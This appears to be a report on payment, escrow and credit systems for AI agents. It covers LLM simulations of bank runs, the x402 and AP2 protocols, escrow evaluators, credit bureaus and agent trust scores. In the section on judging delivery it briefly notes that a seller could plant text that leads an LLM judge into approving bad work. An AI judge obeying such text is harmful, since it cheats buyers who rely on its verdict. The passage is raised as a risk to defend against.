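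In the bank run, 15 depositors each had one unit in a bank and could withdraw it in any of 12 rounds. The bank had 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 of long-term assets. Each unit of assets would pay 1.131 at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sold it early. Depositors who stayed to the end would get 1.114. Once its cash was gone, the bank had to fund each withdrawal by selling assets that would have brought in 1.33 at the end, which left less for those who stayed.

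In the debt rollover, eight lenders decided at different times whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose own assets paid out later. In crowdfunding, 15 investors could each pledge one unit to a project that needed 14, and were refunded if it didn't launch. When the models couldn't communicate or make agreements, they failed in 77% of bank runs and 83% of rollovers, although both games would have ended well if everyone had waited. Only 23% of crowdfunding projects failed, probably because hesitating did no immediate damage.

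Fu and colleagues then let agents make binding promises in three ways. In the first two, the bank, borrower or founder could pay agents to commit or ask them to commit for free. In the third, the depositors, lenders or investors could form their own coalition, whose members saw how much the group had committed. The table gives the percentage of the 35 runs in each case that failed.

| | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
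|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 77 | 83 | 23 |
| Paid commitments | 46 | 49 | 3 |
| Unpaid commitments | 29 | 37 | 14 |
| Participants' coalitions | 26 | 43 | 14 |

Paying was less effective than asking in the two debt games. The promised payments added to the debts of the bank or borrower, which tended to make few offers. Results also varied widely between models. With coalitions, five of the seven models survived every bank run, while the two GPT models failed in nine runs out of ten.

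Commitments helped most when they came early. If an early withdrawal returns exactly one unit, the bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. So once seven depositors have committed, the other eight can't bring it down while those seven stay. Across all the games, runs in which more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. This is partly a correlation, since models inclined to stay may also commit sooner. But commitments seem to have reassured other agents too. In bank runs with coalitions, depositors that hadn't joined put their chance of withdrawing at about 20%, while without agreements the figure rose towards 53%.

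FRAIL's method may exaggerate how often models cause runs. Agents stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator drew the decision at random using that probability. A depositor that states 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, even if it would have stayed every time when asked for a yes or no.

### Could a debt ledger suffer a run?

A credit network could suffer something much like the rollover game. Suppose the cleaner owes five partners $4 each, payable on demand. It has $6 in its wallet, and customers owe it $30, due on Friday, so it can easily cover its debts by the weekend. But if two partners ask for payment today, it can pay only one in full. The others see the default and cut its credit. It then can't buy the computing it needs to finish its current jobs, and some of the $30 may never arrive. Software could make this worse, because agents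 can lower their credit limits within seconds of a bad report.

Mutual credit is less vulnerable to runs because members of a system like WIR can't demand cash for their credits. They can still lose confidence, in which case they rush to spend their credits and refuse to accept more. This looks more like the baby-sitting co-op with too many coupons than like a bank run.

The remedy is harder to transfer than the problem because FRAIL's simulator enforced every commitment and certified every disclosure, so no agent could break a promise or lie about how much others had committed. A smart contract could do some of this enforcement by making lenders give a day's notice before they lower a credit limit. That would give the cleaner time to collect its $30, but also give a dishonest borrower a day to use up its remaining credit.

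Fu and colleagues also filled each game with copies of a single model and guaranteed that waiting would pay off if everyone waited. Agents owned by strangers are unlikely to share a model or have that guarantee. In a real market, a lender that demands its money early may be panicking, or it may have noticed that the borrower is a fraud. FRAIL didn't test whether agents can tell the difference, and a coalition that had promised to keep lending to a fraud would lose more.

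## Immediate payment, escrow and proof of delivery

Agents can avoid bad debts and runs by not lending. Most agents that trade today pay for each purchase immediately, usually in stablecoins. This makes a ledger of debts unnecessary, but the buyer still has to trust the seller to deliver.

### An x402 purchase step by step

The most widely used payment protocol for agents takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in the 1990s for future use. Hardly anyone used the code until x402 launched in May 2025, according to *Tempting the Agent*. The protocol came from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company. Suppose the bicycle company's agent wants tomorrow's weather forecast from a server that charges one cent:

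1. The agent asks the server for the forecast, much as a browser asks for a web page.
2. The server refuses with status code 402. Its reply gives the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address of the seller's wallet.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent from its own wallet to that address, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
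5. The server sends the forecast.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the payment. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't send the money elsewhere.

The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, put the average fee at 1.7 cents, which is more than the price of the forecast. Fees are lower on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments there over 280 days and estimated the fees at about $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. If facilitators stopped covering this fee, it would take about a quarter of the revenue from a one-cent sale.

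A seller can lose money by delivering too early. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of four protocols and searched them for series of permitted steps that end badly. They found 40 previously undocumented problems. In one, a server releases its product before the Cardano blockchain has confirmed the payment. The blockchain then drops the payment, so the seller is never paid. The x402 rules for Cardano recommended waiting for confirmation but didn't require it. Over 25,000 test payments reported in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) confirmed that attackers can exploit weaknesses in how x402 ties payments to services. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes that servers begin costly work only after the blockchain has confirmed the payment or locked the money. This protects the seller, but the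 buyer always has to pay first.

### Mandates, challenges and cards

Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain company, published the Machine Payments Protocol in 2026. It works much like x402. The seller's server issues a payment challenge, the agent answers with a credential, and the server returns a receipt. The main difference is that the protocol does not prescribe how the money moves. Its volume is still small, at about $270,000 according to Ramji and colleagues.

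Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, deals mainly with whether an agent had permission to buy something. For example, a principal might allow its agent to spend up to $50 on trip data by Friday. AP2 uses signed digital documents, called mandates, to record the principal's limits and the exact purchase the agent settled on. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the parties can check whether it exceeded its authority. AP2 was at version 0.2 when *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it in October.

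Mastercard Agent Pay and a similar service from Visa give an agent a token, with limits on its use, in place of the principal's card number. Cards suit larger purchases because of their fees, and a buyer can usually dispute a charge. Mastercard's October 2026 press release, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?*, presents a demonstration of Agent Pay for Machines, the company's version for payments between agents. Card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can't count them as they can x402 payments.

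Many of the same companies also back x402. In July 2026, its foundation became part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Grigera Naón reports that the x402 foundation started with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. The payments company Block joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). Some products are less advanced than their announcements suggest. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets for agents in August, users could only reserve a name, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026).

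### How much agents actually buy

Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, Ramji and colleagues counted 66.1 million x402 payments across 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total. This averages roughly 421,000 payments a day, worth $39,000 combined. The median payment was one cent and the mean was about nine cents. Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the main stablecoin used for x402.

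Many payments may not be purchases. Ling and colleagues traced the wallets behind $44.1 million of payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. Their total is higher than that of Ramji and colleagues, partly because it covers a longer period and includes payments from a wallet to itself.

| What the wallets showed | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| The money went back to the same wallet or around a closed loop | 21% |
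| The money stayed within a group of linked wallets | 64% |
| The money reached a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15% |

Payments between linked wallets are poor evidence of trade between strangers, though they aren't necessarily fraudulent. A company that manages wallets for many agents may be moving its own funds. The payments in the table's first row made up 54% of the money, which leaves at most $20.3 million that could be real trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The amount of real trade could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

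Sellers' listings also make the market look larger than it is. The main x402 catalogue had 25,163 offers on Base, but these were linked to only 811 different wallets, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Repeat business also seems to be rare. Of the 136,646 buyers in Ramji and colleagues' 90-day sample, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. About half of the buyer-seller pairs had traded just once. Many of these buyers may have been tests or fakes, but a genuine buyer in such a market has little experience of its own by which to judge sellers. Such a buyer would benefit most from a shared record, provided that the record excluded the fakes.

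### Why someone always has to go first

An agent that pays one cent for a bad forecast loses little and can buy elsewhere next time. But a seller that cheats 100,000 buyers of a cent each makes $1,000, and no single buyer has a good reason to pursue the seller. The company has the same problem, with more at stake, when it pays the data cleaner $4 in advance. Sun and colleagues found that x402, AP2 and the Machine Payments Protocol can establish that a buyer authorised a payment, but not that the seller did the work properly.

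Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, describe two parties that each have a digital item and a description of the item they want. A fair protocol has to meet three conditions:

- If both parties are honest and neither backs out, each gets the item it wanted.
- An honest party always reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation.
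- If one party cheats, the honest one loses nothing of value.

Under strong fairness, the protocol itself guarantees the third condition. Under weak fairness, an honest party might lose out, but it gets evidence it can take to a court or another arbiter. Weak fairness is worth little in a $4 trade, because going to court would cost far more than the file.

Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties can't achieve strong fairness without a trusted third party. Roughly, the reason is that each message can help only the agent that receives it. Neither the company nor the cleaner has what it wants at the start, and both do at the end, so at some point one must have everything it needs while the other doesn't. The agent that has what it needs can then stop. Agreeing to send both items at the same moment doesn't help, because messages take time to arrive and neither agent can tell a slow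 partner from one that has quit.

The theorem covers what a protocol can guarantee, not whether an agent would cheat if it could. Without a third party, reputation can still make unfair outcomes rare, but not impossible.

In an optimistic protocol, a third party steps in only when something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed one for exchanging digital signatures, in which either side can force a prompt and fair ending without the other's cooperation. A method that Pagnia and colleagues describe could work for the data cleaner. The cleaner encrypts the file with a random key, encrypts the key so that only the third party can read it, and signs both. The company receives this package, which it can't open, and pays the $4. An honest cleaner then sends the key. If the key doesn't come, the company takes the package and its proof of payment to the third party, which can unlock the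 file.

The third party does nothing in an honest trade, so it costs very little. If the cleaner encrypted the package wrongly, the third party can prove the cleaner was at fault. But it can recover only what is in the package, so if the cleaner correctly encrypted a useless file, someone still has to judge the file. The company also can't get its $4 back unless someone held the money in the meantime.

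### Escrow under ERC-8183

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller meets agreed conditions. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way for agents to do this with a smart contract on Ethereum, a large blockchain, and others like it. It has been a draft since February 2026. The data-cleaning job would go like this:

1. The company creates a job that names the cleaner, an evaluator and a deadline. The evaluator is the party or program that will decide whether the cleaner delivered what it promised.
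2. The two sides set the price, and the company deposits $4 in the contract. It can't withdraw the money on its own before the deadline.
3. The cleaner does the work and submits a reference to the file, such as a short code computed from its contents.
4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the cleaner, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, the company gets its $4 back.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the company.

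Agents already use this general kind of escrow. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, run by the company Virtuals, a buyer can make an x402 payment into an escrow contract, which later pays the seller. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that every job there goes through the same contract, which deducts platform and evaluator fees.

Under ERC-8183, nearly everything depends on the evaluator, and there is no appeal. The standard allows the company to act as its own evaluator, so the company could receive the file, reject it and take back the $4. The cleaner would then be no safer than if it had worked first and hoped for payment. A participant in the *ERC-8183* online discussion pointed out that the cleaner might instead control the evaluator through a second address. The escrow then pays the cleaner for no work, and the record looks like that of an ordinary completed job.

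An evaluator can also harm the seller by going offline, because the company gets its money back when the deadline passes, even if the file is perfect. Sun and colleagues found that ERC-8183 therefore doesn't guarantee that an honest seller gets paid.

In the example code published with the standard, the evaluator can earn a percentage of the price for approving a job but gets nothing for rejecting one. An evaluator that cares only about fees would approve everything, at least until buyers noticed and stopped choosing it. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove this bias, but someone would then have to pay the evaluator for rejected jobs.

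An escrow contract can check delivery itself when the product is also on the blockchain. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent that converts one digital currency into another. An add-on to the contract can block the seller's submission until the seller has deposited the new currency, and then release that currency to the buyer when the evaluator approves, so the seller can't collect its fee without delivering. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem because the blockchain's operators together act as the third party. But at the start, the add-on also gives the seller the buyer's money to convert. A refund at the deadline covers only the fee, so the buyer still has to trust the seller not to keep that money.

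*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adds compensation to escrow. The seller's side puts up a bond, which goes to the user if a verifier finds that the agent broke a rule and is otherwise returned. One such rule requires each payment to go to an approved merchant and stay under a cap. A program can check such rules from the agent's logs, but an agent could obey them all and still deliver a useless file.

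### Five ways to judge delivery

The evaluator can be a person, a language model or a program, and can use several kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it can establish | Tasks it suits | Cost for a one-cent purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the job | The same input gives the same output | Repeatable computations | About as much as the original work |
| Cryptographic proof | The output meets an exact condition | Sorting, format checks, calculations | Usually far more than a cent |
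| Attested hardware | A certain program ran on a genuine chip | Answers from a named model, work on private data | Low per answer, but blockchain fees can exceed a cent |
| Arbitration | People think the work is good enough | Large jobs that need human judgement | A dollar or more |
| A model as judge | A model thinks the work is good enough | Text, code and other varied work | Less than a cent for short work |

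Re-running the data-cleaning job would cost the company another $1.50 in computing. It could save money by checking one job in 20 at random, but a seller that cheats would then be caught only one time in 20, so if cheating saves it a cent, the penalty would have to be more than 20 cents to deter it. A seller that can return under a new name might ignore such a penalty unless it had already deposited a stake, money it loses if it misbehaves. Re-running also works poorly for language models, which can give different answers to the same question even when the seller is honest.

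Cryptographic proofs work when the parties can write the condition down exactly. For example, a seller can prove that it sorted a list correctly without the buyer sorting the list again. Checking the proof usually takes little computing, but producing it often takes much more than the job itself. For the bicycle data, a proof could cover duplicate rows and date formats, but it would have to rely on a trusted list for the correct station names.

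Proofs can also restrict what an agent does while it works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to organise a three-night trip. The agency's agent runs inside a controlled environment that also holds the family's payment and a passport. To use one of the contract's tools, the agent must supply a proof that the action meets the contract, and a computer checks it. This can prevent a forbidden action before it does damage, whereas a refund only comes afterwards. But the two sides must first agree that the written rules express what they want, and they must rely on the tools to report accurately what they do.

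Attested hardware gives a buyer evidence of which program the seller ran. A secure part of a chip runs the program and signs a statement identifying it. This helps a buyer that has paid for an answer from an expensive model and fears getting one from a cheap model. *TessPay* (2026) combines such statements with signed receipts for the agent's calls to models and other tools, and stores a short code for this evidence on a blockchain. Recording each one-cent purchase separately would cost the seller more than the purchase price, since the average fee is 1.7 cents. The buyer also has to trust the chip's maker, and the signed statement doesn't show whether the program did good work.

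Human arbitration can handle questions that the other methods can't, such as whether a logo looks professional. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, picks jurors with probability proportional to their deposits, so splitting a deposit among many fake names gives nobody extra influence. The main limit of human arbitration is cost. Five minutes of a juror's time at $12 an hour costs $1, the price of 100 one-cent purchases. Ramji and colleagues make the same objection to paid evaluators in general and mention minimum charges of $1.

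A language model could judge a short answer for a fraction of a cent. At 50 cents per million tokens (word fragments), reading a 2,000-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. But the seller writes part of what the model reads, and Sun and colleagues warn that it could add text that leads the model to approve bad work. They also warn that judges that share a model or a source of information can make the same mistake. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, the buyer pays five times as much as for one judge and gets no improvement in accuracy.

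Sun and colleagues compared 12 systems and standards, and none fully guaranteed that it would reject bad work, though seven could do so under extra assumptions, such as trust in a chip maker. None fully guaranteed that good work would be accepted either.

Checking every one-cent purchase will often waste money, so it makes more sense for buyers to share the cost of occasional checks. A $1 inspection of the weather seller costs 100 times the price of a forecast, but if 1,000 buyers use the result, each pays a tenth of a cent. This is a good reason to keep a shared record of sellers' conduct even when nobody lends, as long as readers can trust the inspection and the seller doesn't change its behaviour afterwards.

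### The intermediaries that remain

Agents that pay immediately still rely on several third parties:

- **The stablecoin issuer** has to keep enough reserves to exchange each token for a dollar. Circle can also freeze USDC in a particular wallet, which would stop an agent from spending it.
- **The facilitator** can't change who gets paid, but it can delay or refuse to submit a payment. Ling and colleagues found a single dominant facilitator on each of the two blockchains they studied. A seller can switch to another or submit payments itself, though it may then have to cover the fees.
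- **The card network**, together with the banks that use it, decides who may take part, sets fees and handles disputes. This gives buyers more protection than x402 does, at a price that makes little sense for one-cent purchases.
- **The evaluator** decides whether an escrow pays the seller or refunds the buyer. If it is a program, the parties rely on whoever wrote the program and supplied its data.

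An agent that buys a one-cent forecast through x402 needs only the issuer and usually a facilitator. It does not need an evaluator because it accepts the risk of losing the cent.

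## Credit bureaus and shared default records

An agent that pays for everything immediately never shows whether it repays debts, so a new lender has little evidence of whether it will. Lenders to people and companies face the same problem, and since the 19th century many have relied on credit bureaus, which collect what each lender knows about its borrowers and share it with the others.

### How a bureau works

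Lenders regularly report to a credit bureau who has repaid and who hasn't. The bureau adds public information, such as court judgments, and matches each record to the right person. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 1999) reproduces an Australian file that identifies a man by his date of birth, licence number, employer, spouse, and current and previous addresses. The file lists three defaults, a court judgment, the lenders that have asked about him, and a failed company where he was a director. In the late 1990s, a lender could buy a basic report for about a dollar in the United States or Britain.

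Each lender would prefer to read the others' records and keep its own private. Most bureaus therefore serve only lenders that report, and fine or expel any that send late or inaccurate data. For a time, American Express contributed nothing, but it bought so many reports that the bureaus kept selling to it.

A public ledger can't enforce reciprocity by denying access to agents that don't report defaults, because anyone can read it. If a buyer doesn't pay the data cleaner, the cleaner gains little by reporting the default, and it can read everyone else's reports even if it doesn't report. The problem is smaller if the ledger records the debt from the start, because an overdue debt then shows up without anyone having to report it.

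### Why rival lenders share

A lender's knowledge of its customers is valuable, but the lender can still gain by sharing it with competitors. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models lenders that each know the people in their own area but nothing about newcomers. Suppose half of all newcomers never repay. To break even on $4 loans, a lender needs $8 from each newcomer who does repay. A reliable newcomer who would earn $6 using the loan has to turn it down, which leaves the lender with those who never repay. If lenders exchange files, each can identify the reliable newcomers and offer them loans with a repayment of little more than $4.

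Lenders in this model have more reason to share records when borrowers move often and differ widely, when the market is large, and when data are cheap to handle. They have less reason when they fear new competitors, which could use the shared files to take their best customers. Agents fit the conditions that favor sharing very well, since they can approach a new lender in seconds. But a new lender to agents may need little more than a wallet and a program, so fear of new competitors could also be strong.

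Guatemala's three main lenders to very small businesses set up a bureau, Crediref, in 2001 because defaults were rising. According to *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009), lenders generally don't mind reporting defaulters but worry that rivals will poach the good customers they reveal. Crediref eased this worry by admitting only lenders that contributed and by hiding which lender had made each loan. Where lenders don't organise a bureau, governments often do. Jappelli and Pagano had answers from central banks in 46 countries, 19 of which had a public credit register that banks nearly always had to report to.

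### Why sharing less can discipline borrowers more

Lenders can share only defaults, or they can also share what they know about a borrower's debts, income and ability. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) shows that sharing this extra information can give borrowers less reason to repay than sharing only defaults.

Suppose 100 agents each borrow $4 to carry out a job, and later borrow $4 again for another. Eighty of them are capable. They succeed and repay 80% of the time, and could raise that figure by preparing more carefully. The other 20 always fail. A successful job earns $12, and a lender needs $4 back on average to break even. After the first loan, 36 agents have defaulted: 16 capable ones and all 20 of the others. Each lender now knows which of its own borrowers are capable, but rival lenders know only what it shares. It charges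 a capable borrower just under the lowest price at which a rival could break even:

| What lenders share | Second loan after repaying | Second loan after defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Defaults only | $5.00 | $11.25 |
| Defaults and ability | $5.00 | $5.00 |

If lenders share only defaults, a rival knows that 16 of the 36 defaulters are capable. A defaulter then has about a 36% chance of repaying the next loan, so the rival would need to charge $11.25. An agent that repaid must be capable, and competition brings its price down to $5. Avoiding a default therefore saves $6.25 on the next loan, which gives agents a good reason to prepare carefully. If lenders share ability too, rivals can see that a capable defaulter was merely unlucky. A capable agent then pays $5 whether or not it defaulted, so it no longer has this extra incentive to prepare.

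This result depends on lenders competing so hard for first-time borrowers that they make no profit overall. In an earlier (1997) model, Padilla and Pagano assumed that lenders could exploit customers whom no rival knew well. Sharing information about borrowers' ability then made them try harder, because they expected to keep more of what they earned. Sharing defaults can also discipline borrowers too strongly, so that they spend more on avoiding default than it is worth. Padilla and Pagano suggest softening this discipline by revealing the ability of a random share of good borrowers.

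A list of defaults also misses an agent that draws on 50 credit lines at once but hasn't defaulted on any of them yet. Jappelli and Pagano (2000), in a survey also called *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, count preventing this kind of hidden borrowing as a separate benefit of sharing. A bureau for agents would probably need to report total debt as well as defaults. Telling lenders which model an agent runs on could weaken its incentive to repay, if lenders forgave defaults by agents that use a well-regarded model. Reporting total debt shouldn't have this effect, since a large debt doesn't excuse a default.

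### What happened when lenders shared

Countries where lenders share information have larger credit markets. In Jappelli and Pagano's comparison of 40 countries in the mid-1990s, bank lending to the private sector averaged 31% of national output in the seven countries without sharing and about 67% in the rest, whether lenders there shared only records of defaults or other information too. After they allowed for growth, the size of the economy, the rule of law and creditors' legal rights, the gap was between 16 and 36 percentage points, though not every estimate was statistically significant. It is unclear which causes which, because a large credit market also gives lenders more reason to set up a bureau. The evidence that sharing reduces defaults is weaker. Bankers rated credit risk lower in countries with sharing, but their ratings also covered risks such as governments seizing investments.

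The Guatemalan bureau gives better evidence because one lender, Genesis, adopted it gradually. Genesis connected its 39 branches in ten waves between August 2001 and January 2003, and de Janvry and colleagues found no sign that the order depended on how well branches were doing. Genesis also didn't tell its borrowers about the bureau, so any early change came from the lender's choices. The share of individual borrowers who left after a loan rose about 14 percentage points from 51%, and the share who were new rose by about as much. New individual borrowers became 24% less likely to run up substantial late fees on their first loan and 53% more likely to borrow again, but their rate of delays longer than two months didn't change. An earlier study of the same bureau, *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries* (Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick, 2007), found that overdue debt across the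 whole portfolio fell by about two percentage points.

In 2004, de Janvry and colleagues ran a randomised training programme that told 5,000 borrowers about the bureau, to test whether people behave better when they know that other lenders will hear about a default. Repayment improved only modestly and temporarily. Borrowers also became 10% more likely to take a loan from another lender, and some coped with the extra debt much worse than others. Most of the bureau's benefit therefore seems to have come from helping lenders choose borrowers, with deterrence adding a little. But the training covered only people who borrowed in groups, where other members already pressed them to repay. Agents that borrow alone might respond more strongly.

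### Access, correction and expiry

A bureau's mistakes can keep people from getting loans, so many countries give them some legal protection. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their files and dispute what they find. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete any disputed item it can't verify. The Act also limits who may buy a report and for what purpose. The Australian file has a simpler safeguard, a printed warning that a listed debt may since have been paid or be in dispute.

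American bureaus must also stop reporting bankruptcies after ten years and most other bad entries after seven. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file and 20,000 without one between 1994 and 1997. Losing the entry couldn't have made people more reliable overnight, but lenders treated them as if it had. People whose credit scores had been just below the middle of the general population moved past another 19% of that population when the entry was removed, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800 on average. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing. By September 1997, people who had lost the entry scored about eight points lower than others who had started with the same score, and they were more often behind on payments.

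Deleting default records therefore makes lenders' assessments somewhat less accurate, but it can also help people recover. Bos and Liberman found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that removing default records earlier in Sweden made people more likely to have a job and raised their incomes. An American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, found that people borrowed more after bankruptcy entries disappeared, but found no effect on jobs or earnings. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) estimate that removing these entries substantially benefits former bankrupts at a modest cost.

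Removing records of default may hurt people who never defaulted. In 2017, American bureaus dropped most court and other public records apart from bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common. Lenders to agents might also disadvantage whole groups, for instance by charging more to every agent that uses the same model as recent defaulters.

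A permanent public ledger makes both correction and forgetting harder. If the cleaner wrongly reports the bicycle company as a defaulter, a later entry can withdraw the accusation but can't erase it, so every reader has to find the correction and believe it. A ledger could instead store only a short code computed from the report, with the report itself on an ordinary server, but whoever ran that server would decide what to delete.

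American expiry rules also apply only to bureaus, not to lenders. Musto points out that a card company may still use a 12-year-old bankruptcy that it recorded itself. On a public ledger, every lender can keep its own copy of every record, so a rule that restrains only bureaus would have no effect. Agents could agree on a scoring program that ignores old defaults, but a lender that thought those defaults informative could run a different program.

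Ten years would be far too long to keep a default on record for an agent whose model may change several times a year. People need expiry partly so that they can start again, but the better reason for expiring software's records is that old entries soon stop describing how it behaves. If entries expire within weeks, though, an agent that cheats can wait for its record to clear.

### Credit scores for agents

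In April 2026, the company Bank of Bots announced what it described as the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to the company's account in FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoins in a wallet it controlled. The agent would then invest the money and manage the repayments itself. Bank of Bots calculates a "BOB Score" from an agent's payment volume, the variety of its trading partners, the age of its account and its repayment history.

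The company didn't give the loan's size, interest rate or due date in the announcement, and it doesn't seem to have said since then whether the agent repaid. No lender appears to have published default rates for loans to agents, so nobody outside these companies can check whether such scores predict repayment. Two of the four inputs, payment volume and number of partners, are also easy to fake, because an agent can raise both by paying wallets its owner controls. Payments among linked wallets are already common on x402.

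Established companies are building "Know Your Agent" registries, named after banks' "know your customer" checks. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* describes several of them. In April 2026 Experian, the bureau that supplied Musto's data, launched Agent Trust, which ties an agent to a verified consumer, issues a token for each transaction and keeps a registry that scores agents on their behaviour. The payments company Nuvei has announced a registry with risk scores, and Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify shopping agents. These systems mainly help merchants decide whether to accept an agent's order, so they are closer to fraud checks than to credit reports. A good score is weak evidence that an agent would repay a loan.

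theCUBE Research objects that the owner of a downgraded agent can't inspect the scoring model and has nowhere to appeal. It wants registries to publish their methods and log each downgrade where anyone can audit it. The author has a commercial interest in selling such logs, but the objection is reasonable, since human borrowers won these rights only through legislation. A permanent record also suits this purpose better than it suits a list of defaults, because it would stop a registry from hiding its own mistakes.

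An engineer's proposal goes further into detail than the companies do. Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. This one had no formal standing and carried an expiry date of 26 September 2026. It gives each agent a score out of 100 with five equally weighted parts:

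- whether someone has verified its code against its stated purpose
- how many of its payments went through without a dispute, reversal or warning
- how consistent its payments are
- how long it has been active
- how few warnings its behaviour has triggered.

Loan repayment isn't one of the score's inputs. The score limits how much an agent may spend. An agent with fewer than 20 points can't spend anything, while one with 80 or more can spend up to $50,000 per payment and $200,000 a day. Reaching the top level takes at least 51 days. Sharif accepts that a patient attacker could do so, but suggests that running an honest operation for that long might cost more than the fraud would earn. That seems optimistic, given that an attacker who reached the top level could spend $200,000 a day.

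Another rule, as written, would punish agents for being impersonated. When an identity check fails, the system treats it as a possible impersonation and takes ten points from the agent whose name was used. An outsider could fail the check three times on purpose and take an agent from 80 points to 50, cutting its limit from $50,000 per payment to $100. The agent's owner can see which part of the score fell, but Sharif includes no procedure for contesting the drop.

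### Who the borrower is

A conventional credit file covers one person or company. An agent combines a model, a wallet, an operator that runs it and a principal it acts for, and a default could be the fault of any of them. If the bicycle company's agent fails to repay a loan, the model may have misread the due date, a thief may have emptied the wallet, the operator's server may have been down, or the company may have decided not to pay.

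A score for the model would follow the software that makes the decisions. This matters because models behaved very differently in Chen and colleagues' purchasing tests. But thousands of unrelated agents can share a model, and an operator can replace an agent's model overnight while the agent keeps its name and score. A score for the wallet would be easy to compute from public payments, but the wallet is also the easiest part of an agent to abandon.

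An operator's score lasts longer than an agent's but may cover too many agents. Crediref had a similar problem with group loans, because it recorded whether the group had repaid but not which member was responsible for any missed payments. De Janvry and colleagues explain that such a record becomes less informative about each member as the group grows. A single score for an operator with 1,000 agents would be little help in judging the agent asking for a loan. The score might still be useful if the operator promised to cover all its agents' debts.

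The principal is often the most sensible borrower to score, because courts don't treat software as a legal person that can owe money. Bank of Bots seems to recognise part of this problem, since it checked the identity of the agent's human operator before lending. If the operator or principal is liable, much of the credit risk is the ordinary risk of lending to a person or business, and bureaus already hold files on those. The agent's own record could add evidence about how well it handles money. Human bureaus link files in a similar way when they list a failed company under its director's name, which makes it harder for the director to leave the debts behind. Linking an agent's record to its principal's file would first require someone to verify who the principal is.

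## Public feedback registries on blockchains

ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, lets almost anyone rate an agent, and no operator can remove the rating. A credit bureau, by contrast, chooses who may report to it and can correct its files. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: for agents' identities, clients' feedback, and independent checks of agents' work. The identity and feedback registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Within four months they held more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, but most of the ratings so far are of little use to a buyer.

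### Registering and rating an agent

Suppose the data cleaner's owner wants strangers to be able to find it. The owner creates an identity token, and the registry gives the agent the next free number. The owner can sell the token like a digital collectible. Feedback stays attached to the number, so whoever buys the token also gets the agent's record.

The owner then links the token to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and the internet addresses of its services. The file can also list the kinds of evidence the agent offers, such as reputation or attested hardware. According to Ethereum's specification, the blockchain can show that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised services work or are safe.

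After a job, the client can post a feedback entry consisting mainly of a whole number, a count of decimal places and up to two tags of the client's choosing that describe what the number measures. In an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a client reports that a server was available 99.77% of the time by entering 9977 with two decimals. A response time of 560 milliseconds is entered as 560 with no decimals. The client can also link to a longer report with a proof of payment, and include a short code computed from that report. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) cautions that a report on an ordinary website may disappear while the entry remains.

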